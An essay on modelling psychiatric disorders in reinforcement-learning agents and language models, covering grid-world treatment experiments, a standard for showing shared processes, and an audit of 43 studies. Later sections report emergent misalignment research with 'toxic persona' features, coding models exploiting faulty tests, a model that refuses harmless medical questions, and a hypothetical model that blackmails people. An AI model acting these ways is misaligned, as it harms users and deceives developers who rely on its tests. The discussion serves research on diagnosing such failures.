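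The second model gave a fixed bonus for every return to a checkpoint. Agents either ignored the bonus or circled the checkpoint forever, like the boat that circled for points, depending on whether endless checking was worth more than the goal. If a circuit takes four steps and the discount factor is 0.99, endless checking is worth about 24 times the bonus. That comes to 0.73 for a bonus of 0.03, which is less than a goal worth 0.9, but 0.98 for a bonus of 0.04, which is more.

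In the final version, each return gave half the bonus of the one before, to imitate reassurance that wears off. A bonus that starts at 0.4 then totals at most 0.8 per episode, so the agent checks a few times and moves on. Prasad tried several doses and kept the range in which checking rose smoothly, so the smooth curve is partly a result of that choice.

### Impulsivity as a low discount factor

The impulsivity setting changes how steeply the agent discounts delayed rewards, but not the rewards themselves. In a corridor, a reward of 0.5 is about three steps away and a reward of 1 is about nine steps away. The far reward is worth more when γ⁹ is greater than 0.5γ³, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.89.

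| γ | Value of near reward | Value of far reward | Agents' choice of near reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (ordinary) | 0.49 | 0.91 | 46% |
| 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 61% |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 56% |
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 100% |
| 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 94% |

Agents with a discount factor below 0.89 almost always took the near reward, as the theory predicts. Above 0.89, they should have taken the far reward, but even the ordinary agents chose the near one almost half the time, probably because they had found it first and stopped exploring. An observer who saw only their choices could mistake this for impulsivity, although their discount factor was normal.

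A low discount factor also captures only part of human impulsivity. Adding the same delay to two rewards multiplies both values by the same number, so the agent's preference between them never changes. People often reverse their preference when both rewards are delayed. For example, someone who would take $50 today over $100 next year may prefer $100 in six years to $50 in five years.

### Moving to a 3D world

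Prasad then tried three of the settings in a 3D world, where a standard image-processing network received raw pixels and no appraisals. The depression setting cut forward moves from 73% to 5% at the middle dose and to zero at the highest dose. The addiction setting raised the share of time spent on the drug from zero to 63–78%.

Prasad calls this a double dissociation, in which each setting affected its own symptom and not the other. The evidence for this is weak. The depressed agents took no drugs, but their rooms contained none, so they could not have taken any. According to the main text, addicted agents moved forward as much as ordinary ones, but in the appendix forward movement fell from 73% to 47% and 49% at the two lower doses. The number of seeds also differs between the main text and the appendix, with five in one and three in the other.

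The anxiety setting had no measurable effect in 3D. Ordinary agents already took the safe route every time, so a penalty couldn't make them more cautious. The test therefore can't show whether the anxiety model works outside grid worlds.

### What happened when the cause was removed

For the treatment experiment, Prasad continued training the most severely affected agents with the faulty setting returned to normal. Matched agents kept the faulty setting. Each condition had five seeds.

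| Disorder | Measure | Fault removed | Fault kept | What the old behaviour earns after treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Deaths | 0% | 53% | Nothing |
| Checking | Checking rate | 0% | 23% | Nothing |
| Addiction | Time on drug tile | 0% | 68% | Nothing |
| Anxiety | Risky route | 20% | 0% | A small reward |
| PTSD | Short route | 20% | 0% | The goal, by a long detour |
| Impulsivity | Far reward | 0% | 11% | The near reward |
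| Depression | Forward moves | 20% | 0% | Nothing |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared after treatment. Anxiety and PTSD mostly persisted. The margins of error around their 20% figures are consistent with one agent in five recovering completely and the other four not changing.

The risky route leads to the large reward, and the safe route leads to one 15% as large. During the original training, the penalty for seeing lava made the safe route the better choice. After Prasad removed the penalty, the risky route became better again, but the anxious agent no longer took it. It stayed anxious because it kept collecting the small reward, and nothing in its experience indicated that the penalty was gone.

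The impulsive agents were in the same position as Schulz and Dayan's child who never waits. With γ restored to 0.99, the far reward was worth nearly twice as much as the near one, but the agents never walked on to collect it.

The depression result is harder to interpret. The treated agents stepped forward 20% of the time, which Prasad counts as partial recovery. An agent choosing at random among three actions would do so 33% of the time. The training program's small bonus for varied actions could have produced the rise by itself. An agent that mostly turns on the spot will rarely reach a goal, so it has little chance to learn that stepping forward leads to reward.

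### Forcing the agent to face what it avoided

Prasad next tried to treat anxiety and PTSD with a version of exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear. Offering a reward for reaching the feared route failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Penalising the safe route worked because the agents incurred the penalty whenever they avoided the feared route, so they began to try alternatives. Prasad gradually reduced the penalty to zero and then tested the agents in the original world.

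The anxious agents now took the feared route 93% of the time, and the agents with PTSD took it 90% of the time. These figures are consistent with full recovery in 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 agents with PTSD. If exposure had been no better than removing the original fault, a result as uneven as the one for anxiety would occur about 1 time in 200.

Prasad describes the persistent avoidance as a "self-reinforcing behavioural habit", but the explanation above requires no habit. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance*, a review of research on animals and people, notes that animals may keep avoiding because they have had too few chances to learn that the threat is gone, or out of habit after they have lost their fear.

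The exposure treatment penalised avoidance itself, which would have weakened a habit too, so its results don't show whether the agents avoided the route out of habit or because they lacked experience of it. Starting some episodes partway along the feared route, with no penalty for avoidance, would be a better test. If the agents then chose that route from the usual starting point, they had only lacked experience.

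### Did theory already predict this?

The treatment result follows from ideas much older than the study, including the "hot stove effect", which Jerker Denrell and James March described in 2001. Learners keep trying an option they overestimate and so discover the mistake, but they avoid an option they underestimate and so don't correct the mistake.

Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. Suppose an option's rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if those results average above zero, or once more if they average below zero. The learner's final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59% of such learners end up with a negative estimate. Bad early results carry more weight because the learner collects less evidence after them.

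This asymmetry also fits another of Prasad's results. Healthy agents given the anxiety penalty developed nearly full avoidance in a quarter of the original training time. They were still using the risky route, so they encountered the new penalty immediately, whereas the anxious agents weren't using it and so didn't learn that the penalty had been removed.

The mathematics of policy gradients gives a more exact account. In Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, the update to an agent's tendency to take action a in state s is proportional to:

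d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in that state, and A(s, a) is how much better that action is than the agent's average choice. Suppose the risky route gives a reward of 1 and the safe one 0.15. An agent that takes each route half the time gets an average reward of 0.575, so the product of the last two terms for the risky route is 0.5 × 0.425 = 0.21. If the agent takes the risky route only once in 1,000 tries, the product is 0.001 × 0.849 = 0.00085. It then has twice as much to gain from switching to the risky route, but learns to switch 250 times more slowly.

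Agarwal and colleagues note that the gradient is zero for a policy that never reaches a reward, however bad that policy is. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, warn that policy gradient methods converge poorly unless training starts the agent in a wide enough range of states.

The formula does not explain everything, because it also predicts slow change in an agent that almost always takes a drug. The addicted agents more likely recovered because their old behaviour no longer earned anything. The bonus for varied actions could then draw them away from the tile, whereas the anxious agents still earned a small reward on the safe route. This would also explain why persistence doesn't depend on whether the original fault was a bonus or a penalty. Prasad could test this by setting the reward on the safe route to zero during treatment. If this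 is right, avoidance should fade without exposure.

Psychiatric researchers had already simulated the treatment as well. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a temporal-difference model from 2008 in which a simulated rodent learned to jump a barrier when a light came on, about ten seconds before a shock. After the shocks stopped, it kept jumping, so it never experienced the later moments that were now harmless. When the researchers removed its ability to jump, it experienced those moments and the values it assigned to them improved. The values only had to recover enough for the animal to start learning from experience again.

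Resistance to treatment was a predictable consequence of ordinary learning, although Prasad is right that nobody wrote it into the reward. The study's contribution is to show this resistance in an agent with a neural network, alongside other disorders from which the agent does recover.

### Where patients differ

In the 2008 model, avoidance eventually faded without treatment. The simulated animal sometimes jumped late, received no shock and gradually became less cautious, as real rodents do. Prasad continued training for a fixed period, so the anxious agents might have recovered with more time. Moutoussis and colleagues point out that patients don't seem to improve this way. They suggest that anxious people may count a harmless outcome as a near miss, which strengthens their fear, a mechanism that Prasad's agents lack.

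People may also return to avoidance after exposure. In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015), 20 volunteers learned that a blue lamp signalled an electric shock, which they could cancel by clicking a button. The researchers then removed the button and stopped the shocks, and the volunteers gradually came to rate the lamp as safe. When the button came back, many clicked it again, although less often than before.

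The volunteers lost nothing by clicking, whereas Prasad's anxious agents gave up most of their reward by avoiding the lava, so the agents had a stronger reason to change. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because Vervliet and Indekeu describe an experiment in which hungry rats returned to a safe platform after exposure even though they lost food by doing so.

The mismatch between treating the agents and treating people is largest for checking. Prasad's checking agents recovered as soon as the bonus stopped, while the first treatment recommended in England for adults with OCD is exposure combined with preventing the usual response. The treatments differ because Prasad modelled checking as a way to earn a bonus, whereas many patients check to prevent something terrible. A patient who always checks the stove never learns that the house would have been fine without checking,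 just as the anxious agent never learns that the lava route is worth taking. If the agent had checked to avoid a penalty, it would probably have needed exposure too.

The addiction treatment also differs from abstinence. Removing the bonus leaves the drug available but worthless, so the agent can still take it and get less reward than it predicted. The bonus is an ordinary reward that the agent can predict. It lacks the surge that keeps the prediction error positive in Redish's model.

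### Mania with impulsivity

Prasad also combined disorders. With mania alone, agents died in 70% of episodes at one dose and 82% at a higher one. When Prasad also lowered γ to 0.8 or 0.6, none died. Prasad argues that reaching the lava takes several deliberate steps, which a short-sighted agent won't take. Prasad therefore predicts that impulsive people with mania will take fewer lethal risks.

This prediction depends heavily on the layout of the grid. The agent needs a plan to reach lava several steps away, but people can do many dangerous things, such as stepping into traffic, in a moment. Putting lava next to the starting square would show whether impulsivity still protects the agent.

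It is also unclear whether the manic agents were seeking danger. They lost up to 0.3 points for every step with the lava out of view, and dying ended the episode. Ten such steps could lose an agent 3 points, so some agents may have died to avoid further losses. A short-sighted agent gives less weight to future losses, so it would have less reason to do this. To separate the explanations, Prasad could make an agent that dies lose the points for all its remaining steps. Agents that died to avoid losses should then stop dying, while agents drawn to danger should not.

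Prasad gives no success rates for the combined disorders. An agent that stood still would also have a death rate of zero, so "protection" might mean that the agent did nothing. When Prasad combined anxiety with severe depression, the agents did stop moving, so they could no longer choose either route.

### A map of disorders

Prasad accepts that the reward settings directly caused the symptoms, but argues that the relationships between disorders emerged on their own. On a map with one axis for pursuing reward and another for avoiding threats, mania supposedly appears as the mirror image of anxiety.

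Anxiety and mania are opposite settings of one term, which penalises low coping potential in anxiety and high coping potential in mania, so opposite behaviour would be unsurprising. The map places anxiety at (0, 1) and mania at (1, −0.2), so their directions from the centre are about 101 degrees apart, close to a right angle rather than 180 degrees. Prasad also used different measures to place different disorders on the same axis, such as drug use for addiction and forward moves for depression, so much of the layout reflects those choices.

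In a second analysis, Prasad took all the behavioural measures for four disorders in one grid world and used a standard statistical method, rather than hand-picked axes, to find the two directions in which the agents varied most. The disorders formed groups with a silhouette coefficient of 0.31. This coefficient compares an agent's average distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and 0 for agents on the border. An agent 0.69 units from its own group and 1 unit from the next would score 0.31, so the groups are distinguishable but overlap. With all doses included, the coefficient fell towards zero. Mania caused no deaths at any dose in this world, so the analysis provides little evidence about mania's main symptom.

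### Correcting the reward or changing the experience

Schulz and Dayan discuss treating machines at three levels, taken from the neuroscientist David Marr. The computational level concerns the problem an agent is trying to solve, the algorithmic level its method, and the implementational level the physical system that carries out that method.

At the implementational level, people take drugs that affect much of the brain at once. Schulz and Dayan suggest that a machine that has become rigid might similarly benefit from stronger reward processing, which could give it evidence against its old behaviour. This would probably not help the anxious agent, because multiplying every reward by ten would also increase the reward on the safe route, and the agent would still have no experience of the other route.

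At the algorithmic level, engineers can reset parameters such as how much an agent explores or how quickly it adapts. Restoring γ in the impulsive agents was such a reset, and it failed because their policy had already stopped collecting the evidence they needed. Resetting exploration might work better. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a term that heavily penalises very small action probabilities, so that the agent never completely abandons an option. They prove that this penalty leads to a near-optimal policy at a reasonable speed, provided that training also starts the agent in the states that matter.

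The computational level includes both the reward and the agent's expectations about its environment. Schulz and Dayan consider rewards hard to correct because designers struggle to specify what they want without side effects. They think expectations are often easier to change, by giving the agent different experience. Prasad could correct the reward unusually easily because the fault was a single known term, but this correction was not enough for four of the seven disorders.

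How much a disorder changes an agent's network is a poor guide to which treatment the agent needs. Prasad compared the networks' responses to the same 1,500 views, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same response. Compared with healthy agents, anxious agents scored 0.87, manic agents 0.75 and checking agents 0.56. Anxiety changed the network least of the three disorders but was the only one that persisted.

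A better guide is how often the agent still does what its designers want. A coding model that exploits a faulty test will keep trying the exploit after developers fix the test, and the failed attempts will train it to stop. But a corrected reward may have no effect on a model that has learned to refuse harmless medical questions. If it almost always refuses, nearly every group of attempts will earn equal rewards and produce no update. Developers would first have to get it to answer, for example by fine-tuning it on good answers.

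Any error in the reward must be corrected before this kind of exposure begins. If Prasad had kept the original penalty for seeing lava, the anxious agents would have had good reason to return to the safe route after the exposure ended. Exposure is also unsuitable when the danger is real, since a robot that refuses to approach a cliff may have learned the correct behavior.

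## What would show that a machine and a patient share a process

Prasad's anxious agents avoided lava and recovered after a version of exposure therapy, much as many anxious patients do. The resemblance doesn't show that the same process was at work in both. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber set out what evidence would show it. They treat the claim that a machine shares a process with patients as an argument with three premises:

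1. Something in the machine changed, and its history caused the change.
2. Nothing other than a process shared with people explains the change.
3. The process fits one theory of the disorder and not that theory's rivals.

For each premise, they adapted a standard of evidence that psychiatrists or psychologists already use.

### Did the history cause the change?

In 1958, Connell described 42 people who had become psychotic after taking amphetamine. Their condition looked just like paranoid schizophrenia, but he insisted that the drug had caused it. Experimenters later produced the same psychosis by giving volunteers high doses, and it cleared up within days of the last dose. The resemblance alone had made amphetamine psychosis only a candidate model of schizophrenia. Snyder then argued that it was a model because the same drugs relieved both conditions.

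Someone who becomes psychotic after smoking cannabis might have become psychotic anyway. Clinicians can't observe what would have happened without the drug, so they rely partly on timing. According to *Cannabis and Psychosis Through the Lens of DSM-5*, they should consider a diagnosis other than substance-induced psychosis if symptoms last longer than a month. *Substance Use Disorders and the Psychosis Spectrum* adds that the substance-induced diagnosis becomes uncertain when symptoms persist longer than expected.

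Testing whether an experience caused a change is much easier in a machine than in a patient, because researchers can compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the experience. If the two differ over repeated runs, the experience caused the difference, although the comparison does not show which part of it did. Researchers can then start a new conversation to see whether the change persists or depended on the earlier context.

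Researchers also have to establish whether an agent has lost an ability or changed its disposition, which a questionnaire score alone can't show. The robot that Nikishin and colleagues overtrained lost an ability, since it could no longer learn well. A model that keeps its skills but makes different choices has changed its disposition.

### Does anything else explain it?

A low score on a memory test may come from poor memory, tiredness or deliberate failure. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* warns that clinicians who overlook this may misdiagnose patients and give them harmful treatment. One way to check for deliberate failure is a recognition test with two answers to choose from on each question. A person who remembers nothing should get about 25 out of 50 questions right by guessing, and would score 15 or lower only about once in 300 tests. Such a low score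 suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

For language models, the most important alternative to a shared process is extrapolation from text. Their training data includes psychiatric textbooks, questionnaires and first-person accounts of trauma and depression. A model that has learned how such texts continue can answer as a patient would, without any process like the patient's. This explanation does not apply to rats that fail to escape a shock or to Prasad's agents, because neither learned from text.

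Schulz and Scheuber propose two tests for extrapolation. One applies when text in the model's context produced the state. At least two other models read the same text and a description of what the researchers will measure, then predict the result once for a person who has read the text and once for a model that has. The researchers decide beforehand how close a prediction must be to count as a match, and they repeat the test with several wordings.

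The forecasting models must come from different developers than the model under test. A copy of that model might predict correctly because it has the same weights, or wrongly because models are poor at predicting their own behaviour, so either result would be hard to interpret. If the independent forecasts are correct, the experiment can't distinguish a state in the model from a continuation of the text. If they are wrong and the result recurs across repeated runs, researchers have a good reason to look for its cause inside the network.

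A state that training has put into the weights needs a different test, because the context contains no text for another model to read. Researchers take a copy of the model from before the training and, instead of training it, put the training examples or a description of the training into its context. If this "told copy" changes in the same way, reading about the training was enough to produce the result.

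If the copy that was told the description doesn't change, it may be unable to use the description, so researchers must first check that it can use one on another task. Even if it can, the lack of change is weaker evidence than a failed forecast, because the same information can have different effects in the context and in the weights. Schulz did not run such a copy in his study of control over rewards, so extrapolation remains untested there.

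### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 the 20 questions about current feelings from a standard anxiety questionnaire (*Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, 2025). The model rated statements such as "I am tense" from 1 to 4, so its total could range from 20 to 80. In some conditions, each question came after a first-person story of roughly 300 words about a trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush. In others, a relaxation exercise followed the story.

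| Text before each question | Average score | What the score would mean in a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Trauma story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Trauma story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Moderate to high anxiety |

The exercises reversed about 63% of the rise in anxiety scores. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written for chatbots, lowered the average score to 35.6. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the scores, but suggest that relaxation texts could help manage a model's emotional states.

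Neutral texts served as controls. A passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any trauma story did, and a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any relaxation exercise did. These controls show that the emotional content mattered, but not why, because a model that was only continuing the text would also respond to that content.

Schulz and Scheuber ran their forecast on this study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to predict how a person who had read the texts would score. All three models correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both the rise and the fall, but not the score for each combination of texts. According to their responses, the models did not know the study, but a model may have learned from a study that it can't describe.

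The forecasts were wrong about two results. The published score had fallen somewhat after the vacuum cleaner manual, but the scores of four newer models did not when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than any model had predicted, and it did so again in repeated runs. That larger fall is the best place to start examining a model's internals, though it isn't evidence of anxiety.

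The correct forecasts do not show that GPT-4 lacked anxiety. They were predictions about people, and their accuracy is no reason to think that people only imitate anxiety. But people feared ambushes before anyone wrote about them, whereas GPT-4's answers could come from anxiety or from imitating what people wrote.

A less obvious measurement can help to distinguish how a response was learned. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps in which people learned to fear a face in one of three ways. Some received a shock after seeing it, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups sweated more when they saw the face. When it flashed by too quickly for them to notice, only the group that had been told about the shock stopped reacting. An experiment on a language model would likewise be more convincing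 if it measured something that published descriptions of anxiety leave out.

### Playing a character

Comparing a trained model with a copy that is only told the information can miss another way text may produce a state. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded bad advice or insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted a character, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". The reward was only a number and contained no description of a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have strengthened something the model already represented.

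They looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into simpler features. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activation increased most after training on bad advice, then found the ten that best controlled the bad behaviour. Adding one they called the "toxic persona" made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it from the retrained models suppressed their misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found features with similar effects in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination.

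Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) generalise this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that training a model on an answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer. This would explain why telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable reduces its other misconduct. A character who cheats with permission is following instructions, so the cheating is no longer a sign of bad intentions. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

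A persona could also explain an apparent psychiatric disorder. Suppose a model bets recklessly after losing because it has taken on the character of a desperate gambler from a novel. A copy told to play that character, with no losses in its context, should bet recklessly too. If it doesn't, or if removing the feature that represents the character from the network leaves the betting unchanged, the persona explanation fails. For states that rewards produce, Schulz and Scheuber also recommend repeating the experiment on a model never trained on language, since it has no characters for the rewards to strengthen.

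Even if a persona is responsible for a model's behavior, the model might still share a process with a patient. To predict a gambler's next bet, it might have to calculate something like the value the gambler places on that bet. Researchers would then have to find out whether that calculation matches a particular theory of gambling.

### Does one theory fit better than its rivals?

The third standard comes from animal research. In 1984, Paul Willner proposed judging an animal model of depression by three criteria. Face validity is the model's resemblance to the human disorder. Predictive validity is whether it responds to treatments that work in people and not to ones that don't. Construct validity is whether the same theory explains both the animal's behaviour and the human disorder.

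*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) recounts that learned helplessness did well on predictive validity because several antidepressants reversed it, while drugs that don't treat depression did not. It did less well on face validity because people with other disorders also show helplessness. *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders* (Belzung and Lemoine, 2011) later refined Willner's list of criteria. It asks separately whether the animal's condition has the right kind of cause and whether it has the same mechanism, which can be cognitive as well as biological.

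A language model's resemblance to patients is weak evidence of a shared process because the model has read descriptions of patients. It can't take an antidepressant, and therapy delivered as text is just another description. Schulz and Scheuber therefore rely on construct validity. The cause must give the machine the same information as it gives the patient, for example that no action affects the outcome, and the machine must perform the calculation that the theory describes.

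To test whether a machine and a patient share a process, researchers need an experiment for which rival theories predict different results. Theories of learned helplessness made the same predictions about decades of experiments, but different ones about silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that could end their shocks. The devaluation experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose could distinguish between theories of compulsion.

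When text in the context produces the state, researchers ignore any successful prediction that independent models also made, but they count every failed prediction against the theory. This rule protects against false claims but also discards some true ones, and nobody has measured how often it does either. Even complete success would show only that a certain calculation is enough to produce the symptom in that machine. It would not show whether patients perform the same calculation or provide any evidence about serotonin or genes.

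### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber applied their standard to 43 studies. They already knew of 15, found 23 in a systematic search of three databases for work from 2022 to September 2026, and added four from a later search for studies of trial-and-error agents. The remaining study was Schulz's own experiment on control over rewards.

Claude Opus 5.5 read every study in full and rated it according to written rules, citing a passage for each rating. GPT-6 Astra then rated all the studies without seeing Claude's results. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies, but less often on whether a study had ruled out alternative explanations. No human rater checked their work. Claude's ratings were:

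| Premise | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history caused the change | 11 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Nothing else explains it | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| One theory fits and its rivals do not | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

The second row adds up to 42 because no alternative explanation applied to one study.

No study met all three criteria, partly because Schulz and Scheuber had only just proposed the forecast and the told copy, which earlier researchers could hardly have used. The 13 contradicted studies are a more serious problem, because their own data supported another explanation. In 12 of them, a description, an instruction or a change in the prompt's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

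Only three studies tested a psychiatric theory against rivals. Isaac Fradkin and colleagues compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and neither theory alone fitted their results. Chalmers and colleagues compared theories of depression by counting symptoms afterwards. Schulz's experiment compared the old and new theories of learned helplessness but did not include a told copy.

Three groups of researchers each have part of what a convincing study would need. Those who study emotion in language models use psychiatric theories and questionnaires, but mostly induce states by describing them to the model. Those who study trial-and-error agents let the agents change through their own experience, but seldom test a theory of a human disorder. AI safety researchers can alter features inside a network, but they test whether a model is safe, not whether it resembles a patient. No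 language model that researchers described in psychiatric terms had acquired its state only through the consequences of its own actions. Even in the slot-machine experiments, half of the prompts hinted at hidden patterns.

### Language models as stand-ins for patients

More optimistically, Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 using language models as experimental systems for research on mental disorders and for early tests of psychotherapies. TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026) describes how they used prompts to induce seven states, including sadness, worry and stress, in six models. A mindfulness exercise then lowered the models' ratings of these states. After a prompt that induced sadness, the models also completed sentences more negatively, a bias that occurs in depressed people.

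Wekenborg and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with animals. A rodent can help researchers study schizophrenia even though it may not have delusions, so a language model could help them study sadness without feeling sad. Researchers can also repeat exactly the same conditions with a model as often as they like. Wekenborg and colleagues say that models have no real emotions, and they leave open whether the results carry over to people.

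The experiment had some good controls. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions*, the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea notes that a neutral condition calmed the models much less than the mindfulness exercise did. But he adds that sadness, anger and disgust did not return to their starting levels, and that the researchers measured the negative bias in only one model. He also questions whether the models reproduced an emotional state or just played a role well.

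Schulz and Scheuber point out that the mindfulness exercise also cut the ratings of models that had received no emotional prompt by more than half. The exercise may therefore be prompting calmer answers rather than treating anything. The analogy with rodents is also weaker than it looks, because a rodent is useful only if something in it works as it does in patients, and whether this is true of the models is the point in dispute.

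The proposal makes more sense if a test on a language model is used to predict how patients will respond. A model trained on a lot of text about therapy might predict well without having any disorder, and researchers could compare its predictions with the results of human trials. The model could then help them choose which therapies to try first, but it couldn't show how a therapy works.

### What an engineer needs to know

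A model that blackmails people because its training data included stories about desperate characters is as dangerous as one that does so because it shares a process with desperate people. An engineer who wants to stop the blackmail therefore does not have to meet much of the standard for showing a shared process.

Psychiatry also distinguishes whether a diagnosis is useful from whether it is valid. *Distinguishing between the validity and utility of psychiatric diagnoses* (Kendell and Jablensky, 2003) reports little evidence that natural boundaries separate most recognised mental disorders. Kendell and Jablensky still count a diagnosis as useful if it gives "nontrivial information about prognosis and likely treatment outcomes", as quoted in *Clinical Utility as a Criterion for Revising Psychiatric Diagnoses*. A classification of machine failures could meet that test even if no machine shares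 a process with a patient.

An engineer still needs the comparison with an identical copy to find out what caused the failure, and a new conversation to see whether clearing the context is enough to fix it. Checking for a persona also helps, because finding one suggests a remedy. When Wang and colleagues gave 200 harmless examples to a model that had learned to write insecure code, it stopped misbehaving on other topics. The engineer can skip the test for extrapolation. Evidence for one psychiatric theory over another matters mainly if the engineer wants to rely on what is known about treating patients.

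The harder requirement is that the classification should work better than ordinary debugging. Engineers already reproduce a failure, read the transcripts, inspect the reward and change one thing at a time. They can also test different repairs on identical copies of an agent, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient, so diagnosis is less useful to engineers.

Suppose an agent has one of six equally likely faults, each with its own repair, and trying a repair takes 1,000 hours of computing. Trying the repairs in random order takes 3.5 attempts on average, or 3,500 hours. If an engineer using a classification picks the right repair first 70% of the time, and otherwise tries the other five at random, the average falls to 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 attempts, or 1,900 hours. If the engineer could pick the right repair first 60% of the time with ordinary debugging, the average would be 2.2 attempts,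 or 2,200 hours. The classification would then save 300 hours, and would be worthwhile only if its tests took less time than that.

Knowing in advance that the obvious repair will fail would be more valuable. How often Prasad's agents still tried the behaviour their designers wanted was a better guide to this than the name of the disorder. That measure comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning, not from psychiatry.

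Tests from psychiatric theories may be more useful than the names of disorders. For example, if a coding model keeps using an exploit, examining its reward shows why it learned the exploit, but not whether it would stop if told that the exploit no longer earns reward. A devaluation test could check this before release. If the model stops at once, an instruction may be enough, but if it continues, it probably needs more training.

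To find out whether such tests help, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same failing agents and the same amount of computing. One group would use ordinary debugging, while the other would also have the list of six fault sites and their tests. Before repairing anything, both would predict which repair will work and whether the failure will appear in a new task. A third group could use persona features, which are a strong competing method for diagnosing language models. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature sometimes predicted misbehaviour before their usual tests detected it. Some of the failures would have to come from ordinary training, because planting faults from the list would unfairly favour the engineers who had it.
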